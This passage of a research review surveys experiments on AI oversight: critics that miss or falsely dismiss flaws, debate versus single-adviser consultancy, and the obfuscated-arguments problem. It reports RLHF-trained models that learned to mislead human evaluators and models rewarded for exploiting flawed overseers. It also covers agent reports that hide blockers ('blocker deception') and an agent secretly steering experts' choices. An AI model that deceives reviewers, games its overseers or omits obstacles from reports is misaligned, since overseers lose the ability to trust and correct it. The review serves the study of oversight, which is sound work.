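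The researchers then repeated the test on seven new models. False reassurance significantly reduced the share of weaknesses that four of them found, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations in the study. One of the new models, kimi-k2.6, called almost every program unsafe and was hardly affected by either kind of note.

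When the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances and 79% of the false alarms. The main problem therefore seems to have been that it hadn't checked the code, rather than that it is harder to prove a check is missing than to find one that exists. Printing the line of code that a note cited did not help, even when that line contradicted the note.

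On a new set of programs accompanied by false reassurance, checking the claims in a separate step and showing deepseek-chat which ones had failed raised its detection rate from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Rewording the notes as claims to verify had initially seemed to help even more, but on new programs the benefit was much smaller and no longer significant.

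A false reassurance is a specific claim that someone can disprove, whereas a critic that misses a flaw produces no claim about it. An explicit "this is safe" may also be more persuasive than the absence of an objection. So although the experiment supports the idea that people scrutinize reassurance less than alarm, it doesn't measure how they react when a critic finds nothing.

### When a critic is worse than none

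A critic's errors do more harm when they all push in the same direction. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied critics that guide automated machine learning, in which software tries different ways of building a prediction model and keeps the best. After each attempt, a language model commented on the results and chose what to try next. The researchers compared its choices with random ones. This study also involved no human overseers.

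A small critic, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. The researchers measured the resulting prediction models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC typically fell by about 0.03, and the largest drop was 0.245, from 0.93 to 0.68. Even perfect guidance would have raised AUC by less than 0.01 on any of these datasets.

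The researchers then deliberately introduced errors. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered performance by less than 0.005 on every dataset, because random attempts still sometimes lead to good options. Errors that always led to poor options did more harm, but on the main datasets the search still worked well until they affected 60% to 90% of attempts.

A simplified model explains the difference. Suppose that, on a share *q* of attempts, the critic chooses the best of *m* random options. On a share *β*, it wastes the attempt, and otherwise it chooses at random. Then *T* attempts are worth, on average,

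*T* × (1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − *β*) random attempts

The critic can help only if *q*(*m* − 1) is greater than *β*, and even then it may not. For example, if it chooses the best of three options on 20% of attempts, it must waste fewer than 40% of attempts.

The harm mostly disappeared when the same critic had more options and more attempts, and it was usually smaller with stronger critics. But Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, did slightly worse than random choice on five of six datasets. These results may not carry over directly to human oversight, because the search software scored every attempt and a human overseer often has no such score. With the scores, bad advice could waste time but could not replace a good result with a worse one.

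In another test without people, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a weaker model's critiques can improve a stronger model's answers, provided the critiques are not misleading. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that rewarding critics for helpful comments made them more helpful but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it trained that ability first.

### Adding a second critic

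A different critique model may catch a flaw that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this, again using only AI models, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 64 of the errors (43%), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (57%).

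The two models still missed many of the same planted errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. An overseer who took agreement between the models as proof that the material was sound would have accepted all 65.

It is also unclear how much using two different models helped. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a gap that could be due to chance. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from using a better reviewer.

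Song also identifies problems with the data. The original output from the Claude reviews no longer exists, so nobody can verify those records. A program decided which errors each review had found, partly by matching Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. The program may therefore have undercounted the errors Claude found and made the mixed pair look better than it was.

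## Debate between two AI advisers compared with a single adviser

When an AI critic wrongly attacks an answer, nobody defends it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and can rebut each other, and a judge decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight. They argued that it would reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. An AI trained to win would then avoid claims its opponent could expose, which would make the assistance self-correcting.

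Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant. Assigning the wrong answer directly tests how judges handle a hostile assistant, because the consultant then chooses evidence to mislead the judge and can respond to the judge's doubts.

### Short debates that did not help

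The first experiments used human advisers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers read science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They argued for a right or a wrong answer to questions about each story, quoting up to three passages in support. Then 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story, chose between the two answers.

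On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone, 73% when they also saw the selected passages, and 72% when they saw the arguments as well. The passages seem to have helped, but the arguments did not.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, because the writers in the first could not answer each other. Sixteen carefully selected judges had up to five minutes per decision. They were right 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the story and passages, a difference that could be due to chance. A payment scheme that encouraged judges to abstain when unsure made them answer less often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

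### Debate against a single adviser

Judges in those experiments could look up answers in the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges. The 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges. Advisers had read the story and could include short quotations, which the software verified as genuine. The judge decided when to end each session.

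Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four.

When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. They had not read the story and rarely began with an opinion, so without help they could have expected to be right about 50% of the time. Their accuracy was still higher, at 60%, so by this measure even a hostile consultant did not cause a catastrophic failure. But these judges knew that the consultant might be lying, while people using a manipulated tool usually have no such warning.

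The judges' confidence was a bigger problem. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

A judge who immediately answered "50%" would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancy judges would have scored better on average by immediately answering "50%".

In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that misled the judge, the honest debater had missed important evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped too early. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve as advisers become more skilled, and consultancy to get worse. Their results with GPT-4 as the adviser match this expectation only loosely. Judges' accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with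 consultancy, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deception. Judges were more accurate when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each argument and having a model select the most convincing. Twenty-one people judged questions about stories they could not read. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The 60% figure comes from a different set of questions, so the size of the gain over no help is approximate. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

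The researchers then varied how persuasive the advisers were, using language models as judges. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because persuasiveness helped consultants most when they argued for the wrong answer. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the debater with the right answer gained more than its opponent. This is the main argument for debate as a defence against a capable deceiver. Human judges were also less accurate when weaker models debated, but this evidence is weaker because those debates covered different questions.

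### What the judges could check

The quotations were probably essential to these successes. In Khan and colleagues' study, software marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Of the 16 human judges who completed a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Another test with an AI judge separated the advisers' quotations from their arguments. The judge's accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy when advisers could only argue, and rose well above its usual level when they could only quote. This agrees with Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, and with Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, in which raters did best when they saw an AI's quotations without its verdict. Debate may help mainly by giving each adviser a reason to supply the evidence that the other leaves out.

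Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. They did not test what happens when the story itself has been altered. Both debaters could then quote the false text, and every quotation would pass verification. This would be a shared error, like the altered scans that misled both radiologists and software. Debate also needs someone to defend the right answer. The researchers guaranteed this by assigning it to one debater, but two copies of a manipulated model might never suggest it.

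Evidence from AI judges suggests that debate helps less when the debaters have no text hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including reading, mathematics, science and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When only the debaters could read an article, debate also usually made judges more accurate than answering alone, but less accurate than reading the article themselves.

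On text questions without a hidden article, judges often did as well answering directly as they did judging a debate. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate. So did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge.

### Judges who already have opinions

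Unlike an unfamiliar story, public health is a subject people often have firm views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, before and after three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers that could cite sources. The study included 448 debates (two advisers) and 448 consultancies (one adviser).

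Debate raised average accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it only from 61.4% to 60.0%. The small change in consultancy is the net result of two large effects, which can be calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Advice | All judges, before and after | Mainstream judges, before and after | Sceptical judges, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63%, 70% | 64%, 71% | 62%, 69% |
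| Consultant who was right | 62%, 84% | 63%, 86% | 61%, 82% |
| Consultant who was wrong | 61%, 37% | 64%, 29% | 58%, 47% |

A wrong consultant lowered accuracy to 37%, well below the 50% expected from guessing and close to the figure of about 38% in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment when the assistant started out wrong. Mainstream judges lost the most accuracy, so holding broadly correct views did not protect them on specific claims. They abandoned a correct answer in 23% of consultancies and 9% of debates. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15 percentage points for mainstream judges and about five for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

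*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with people that did not rely on hidden texts. Participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Each person judged one session, and about half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy, which uses a single adviser, left it at about 50% (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

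The comparison between the two methods is less conclusive. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and a rough test of their final scores gives a *p*-value of about 0.25. A final accuracy of 58% is also far below the 88% in Khan and colleagues' study, though the questions and the judges' starting beliefs differed. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy after debate to 65%.

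AI judges in the same study responded less consistently to debate. Among those not instructed to hold a particular belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Results with AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people will respond.

### A fairer test of the single adviser

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time makes consultancy easy to beat. A real assistant might be right 90% of the time, in which case following its advice could work better than listening to a debate. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

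Rahman and colleagues' results give a sense of how much the mix matters. If the consultant is right on a share *a* of claims and people respond as they did in the study,

accuracy with a consultant = 0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

People using a single adviser would match debate's 70% accuracy if the adviser were right about 70% of the time (*a* ≈ 0.70). On ordinary questions, a single adviser that was right more often than that would have been the better choice. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' study gives a threshold of about 86%, if half the consultants were honest. People might also trust a more reliable adviser more, which would make them more accurate when it is right and less accurate when it is wrong.

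The criticism is strongest when it is about everyday usefulness. But an adversary can push *a* far below its usual level, as Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions did, and assigning wrong answers is a way to measure what happens when *a* is that low.

Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the adviser choose its own answer, and it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. A single adviser convinced AI judges about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also accepted somewhat fewer right ones. On tasks with a hidden article, a single adviser still led to higher overall accuracy than debate.

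Recchia and colleagues mention a 2025 critique that proposes measuring how well a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. Another response is to compare debate with a stronger baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge sees a separate case for each answer but the advisers never reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that debate still led to more accurate verdicts, even when each debater had only one turn. With no chance for rebuttal, the two formats looked identical to the judge, so training advisers to beat an opponent apparently made their arguments more useful in themselves.

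### Errors that neither side can find

Debate is supposed to work even when the full argument is too long for anyone to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI writes the code, and another objects that a function gives the wrong result. They narrow the dispute to one step, then to a library that the step uses, then to which version of that library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

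To expose an error in a debate, the honest debater must know where it is. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can locate the error. The judge does not know it is wrong and can hardly tell it from an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

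Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the honest debater can always tell which half contains the error, ten rounds of halving will isolate it. If the debater has no idea where the error is, checking 20 steps at random will find it only 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a number so large that finding its factors is practically impossible. A standard test can prove that the number has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks a suitable value X and argues that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it, and therefore has none at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater cannot reliably say which, because being able to do so would let them find the factors.

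A judge might see through this trick, because the honest proof is much simpler. But Barnes and Christiano say that similar arguments were possible on all the physics questions they studied with human debaters, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string, and that these were harder to tell from honest arguments. The honest debater can say only that the argument probably contains a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge will therefore reject many sound arguments by accepting that objection, or accept unsound ones by dismissing it.

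The critics in Saunders and colleagues' study had a similar weakness, since they may have detected flaws they did not state. Debate gives an AI a reason to reveal a flaw it can locate, but that doesn't help if it cannot locate one. The human experiments on short stories hardly tested this, because the honest debater could search the whole story for contrary evidence.

### Estimating where the error might be

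Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the error. It works as follows:

1. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The other AI, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
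4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the prover has hidden an error that neither AI can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the smaller claims. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is unreasonable, which it cannot reliably do without knowing where the error is. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation.

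The drawback is that the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose an argument is correct only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step has a probability of 99.99%, the whole argument has a probability of about 90%. If each has a probability of 99.9%, this falls to 37%. Few people could tell 99.99% from 99.9% when judging a step, so the argument is unstable. An argument based on a program passing many overlapping tests can be more stable, because the conclusion does not depend on any one test.

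The method needs stability in order to be useful, but not in order to be safe. If an honest prover can find only unstable arguments, the judge will reject a correct answer. That is a graceful way to fail if the overseer can turn to an expert, but it could rule out many of the difficult questions for which people want AI advice. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments that are short or robust enough to check. (An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects.)

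The guarantee against a dishonest prover also holds only on average across questions, so training could leave the AI dishonest on a small fraction of them. An adversary who chose the questions could choose mostly from that fraction. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a later method that fixes this problem in theory by making honesty the best strategy on each question, whatever the opponent does.

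These results are mathematical, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the human's answers as the standard of truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for people making mistakes when they carry out a check, so its guarantees depend on how often that happens. Such mistakes are common even in short debates. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

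## Answers trained to win human approval

Debate researchers have an adviser argue persuasively for the wrong answer to see how judges cope. Training that rewards whatever a human reviewer accepts can also produce persuasive wrong answers, even when nobody asks for them.

Developers often train language models, including McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict people's judgments, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This training favours errors that reviewers are more likely to miss.

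Suppose reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic mistakes but only 20% of invented quotations. If a model's wrong answers are evenly split between the two, reviewers accept 45% of them. If training shifts the split to 10% arithmetic mistakes and 90% invented quotations, they accept 73%, although they are no worse at catching either kind.

Reviewers may also like being agreed with. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research finding that people in Anthropic's preference data tended to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful and more agreeable, a tendency called sycophancy.

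### Reviewers with three to ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on real reviewers, using small models that are now several generations old. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34 per program.

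The training rewards imitated human judgment. For reading, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as closely as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59, compared with 0.63).

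The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and ten engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program on them. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training |
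|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the rise.

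With the task-specific reward, readers were right 41.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though they had the passage in front of them. Nobody measured how the same readers would have done without the model's argument. In Parrish and colleagues' first debate experiment, workers with 90 seconds and no arguments were right 68% of the time on questions with tempting wrong answers. The two experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that the arguments made readers less accurate.

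Error rates rose for over 70% of the readers and 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people cannot account for the results. With only ten programmers, though, the programming result was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests on them.

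### Why the evaluators' aids failed

Three minutes is too short to check an argument against a passage of several thousand words. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the untrained model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments often contradicted themselves. The trained model's arguments were more consistent. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates had software that verified quotations, but these readers had to search the passage for quotations themselves.

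Running the programs should have been a stronger check, since a program that fails a valid test is wrong. The untrained model's faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but the trained model's could pass all of an evaluator's tests and still fail others. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, but only the untrained model's failed the evaluator's own tests. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing.

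Training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators made the same error by relying on them too. Tests of a different kind might have caught more of the faults.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The researchers also tested a probe, an automated tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad output. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF-trained model, probing did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberately trained faults may therefore miss faults that arise from ordinary training.

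### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the training was far from ordinary. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task were not given the story, so they could reward plausible arguments but could not check whether they were true. The model being trained was given only about the first tenth of an average story. By GPT-4o's assessment, this was too little to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions, so the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to be persuasive.

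The critics then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They also tried the newer model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, and they had defined reward hacking as that combination of falling accuracy and rising reward. The original pattern therefore depended on more than the missing text. Their definition is stricter than the original claim, because it excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays the same.

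According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the missing information as deliberate, because real reviewers often can't check a long source either. This is a reasonable model of some supervision, but the paper did not mention it, and a developer who has the source text would normally give it to reviewers.

The critique does not overturn the finding about people, because the evaluators did see the passage and accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems. The experiment is best read as evidence of what can happen when a reward cannot distinguish true answers from plausible ones. It provides little evidence about how often standard RLHF causes the problem or how large the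 effect usually is.

The critics accept that training on users' feedback has caused misleading behaviour in real products. Williams, Carroll and colleagues argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025) that rewarding a model for signals such as a thumbs-up gives it an incentive to manipulate susceptible users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

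*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between ratings and honesty. After RLHF, over 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In marketplace-based tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results do not show how many false claims people believed.

### Simulated overseers with known flaws

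An oversight method may look safe only because training did not happen to find its weaknesses. Researchers tested this in 2025 by giving a model extra reward for exploiting its overseer. They used a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which the model gives a one-word clue and a fixed program guesses words related to it. The game has six good words and four bad ones, and the model scores a point for each good word the program picks before it picks a bad one.

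The overseers were short programs with known flaws. A "lazy" one ignored two of the good words, a "negligent" one ignored two of the bad words, and a "biased" one underestimated how closely two of the bad words matched the clue. The researchers compared three methods of oversight:

1. The overseer estimated the score directly.
2. The model named the words its clue was meant to suggest, and the overseer judged whether the guesser would pick them all.
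3. The model named its target words, and a critic tried to name a bad word that the guesser would pick before one of them.

In some training runs, the model also earned a bonus when the flawed overseer rated its clue higher than a flawless one would have.

| Overseer | Method | True score, without and with the bonus | Overseer's judgments that were right, without and with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
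| Flawless | Direct estimate | 3.29, 3.29 | 100%, 100% |
| Negligent | Direct estimate | 2.78, 1.73 | 43%, 25% |
| Negligent | Named targets | 2.70, 2.35 | 71%, 67% |
| Negligent | Critic | 2.95, 2.87 | 91%, 91% |
| Biased | Direct estimate | 2.69, 1.46 | 41%, 22% |
| Biased | Named targets | 2.76, 2.38 | 71%, 65% |
| Biased | Critic | 2.60, 2.40 | 72%, 65% |

The true scores fell most with direct estimates. Direct estimates can be compared with the others on true scores but not on accuracy, because estimating an exact score is harder than making a yes-or-no judgment.

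The negligent overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, while the true score fell by more than a third. With a milder flaw, in which the overseer ignored one bad word, a bonus half as strong still cut the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's estimate by only about 0.05. Even without a bonus, the true score tended to level off during training while the flawed overseer's estimate kept rising. With the bonus, the true score rose at first and then fell.

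Each method compensated only for the flaws it was designed to address. Naming the targets fully protected the lazy overseer, which no longer had to search the good words. The critic also protected the negligent overseer by pointing out bad words it would have ignored. Neither method corrected the biased overseer, because it still made the final judgment and its bias affected that judgment. However good the critic is, a person who cannot recognise a valid objection has the same problem.

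Named targets also gave less protection than the table suggests. The researchers replaced the language model with a search program that tried random clues and kept the one with the highest reward. With the negligent overseer, the bonus cut the program's true score from 2.16 to 1.09 when it named targets, almost the same drop as with direct estimates. With a critic, the score stayed at 3.07.

The game was unusually easy for critics because a single bad word could be enough to show that a clue failed. A plan or a proof may have no single error that is so decisive. The flaws in judgment were also simple and fixed, whereas people's mistakes vary with the question, their fatigue and what they have just read.

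### Helper models that can be exploited

The Codenames critic was itself a trained model, and the clue-giver could earn the bonus when the critic's mistakes led the overseer to accept a bad clue. The critic performed well in that simple game, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the non-profit AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, argues that such helpers are a weak point in most plans for supervising advanced AI.

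These plans use helper models to train or check a main model, but the essay argues that every machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task is probably open to attack by someone with moderate resources. If the helper's verdict determines the main model's reward, exploiting the helper earns reward, so training will push the main model to do it. The essay therefore rates the risk as high for RLHF and scalable oversight, and lower for imitation learning, where the main model only copies examples, and for tools that inspect a finished model without influencing its training.

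The essay's most striking evidence for the second step comes from the board game Go. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of games against it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo's high average skill did not make it reliable against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses.

The essay also considers objections. Results from Go may not carry over to other tasks. Some weaknesses come from incompetence and may disappear as systems improve, and more training data has already made image classifiers harder to fool. People can correct a reward model during training, although the main model may find new weaknesses faster than they can respond. FAR.AI's subjective guesses in 2023 were a 20% chance that someone would solve the problem before AI transformed society, 45% that the solution would come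 afterwards and 35% that it would never come.

Another objection is that the Go attack came from a system trained specifically to beat KataGo. A model in ordinary training may search less thoroughly for a helper's weaknesses, or it may find a better strategy than exploiting them, as Chandna and colleagues' model did when they gave it the full story.

An answer can also fool the helper without fooling the overseer, who may notice that a critic has approved obvious nonsense. But the FAR.AI essay points out that scalable oversight offers no protection against an answer that misleads both.

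### How success changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had language models play both roles in four games and gave each model a separate rating for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

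overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's. The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, 36% when the overseer is 100 points behind, 24% at 200 points and 9% at 400.

A model's rating in a game also depends on its general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena. They describe this relationship as a rising line with a plateau at each end. Below some level of ability, a model is too weak to play properly, and small improvements don't change its rating. Above that level, its rating climbs steadily until it plays as well as the game allows. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, whatever their general ability.

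Oversight weakens faster when each point of general ability adds more to the overseen model's score in the game. Suppose the overseer and the model start even, and the model gains 400 points of general ability while the overseer stays the same. If each general point adds a quarter of a point in the game, the overseer's chance of success falls to 36%. If each adds a full point, it falls to 9%.

In this model, oversight fails gradually, with no particular gap at which it collapses. With a slope of one, a 50-point gain by the AI system lowers the overseer's chance of winning by at most about seven percentage points. The decline can still look sudden if a new system is hundreds of points better than the last, or if it crosses the level at which it begins to play competently after a long period in which improvement seemed harmless. Much of the smoothness is an assumption, since the researchers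 chose both the Elo formula and a line without jumps.

The four games gave different slopes:

- In Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer, both roles improved with general ability, but the villagers (the overseers) improved faster.
- In debate, better judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them.
- In a coding game, general ability helped the models that planted hidden faults more than those that looked for them. This was because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, and their working faults were no harder to detect.
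- In a role-playing game about an AI trying to escape, only the overseers improved.

Engels and colleagues used these slopes to estimate how likely a chain of oversight is to succeed when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link must succeed, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points and the best number of links, they estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the coding game and 9.4% for the escape game. The debate figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

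These percentages come from extending fitted lines to chains that nobody ran. The researchers also told the models to behave badly, and that behavior may differ from what training produces. No people took part. The slopes are more useful than the percentages. They suggest choosing forms of oversight in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen, and measuring this before the gap between the two becomes large.

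### Reports that leave out obstacles

An AI agent's report can mislead an overseer by omission. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The new models did about as well as the earlier one on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

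If an agent cannot open one of five sales files and reports a total from the other four, the total may look plausible. The overseer then has nothing specific to check, just as when a critic misses a flaw.

OpenAI's finding is about what the models wrote, so it does not show whether people accepted more bad work or whether training for approval caused the omissions. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The models can therefore often report an obstacle when told to, but an overseer who uses them without such instructions may not see the same reduction.

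## Analysts whose AI agent was secretly given a preference

In almost all the experiments so far, a tool's answer was either right or wrong. But experts often have to choose between options that are both reasonable. For example, an economist evaluating a training scheme could reasonably measure its effect on either wages or employment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in such work, an AI agent may write the code and run the numbers, but the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

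Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption at Anthropic in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused an outcome. Each spent about an hour analysing data with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. For each of five decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about the assigned preferences.

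### Four choices with two reasonable answers

Participants acted as lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a news report from the Chinese site 凤凰网.

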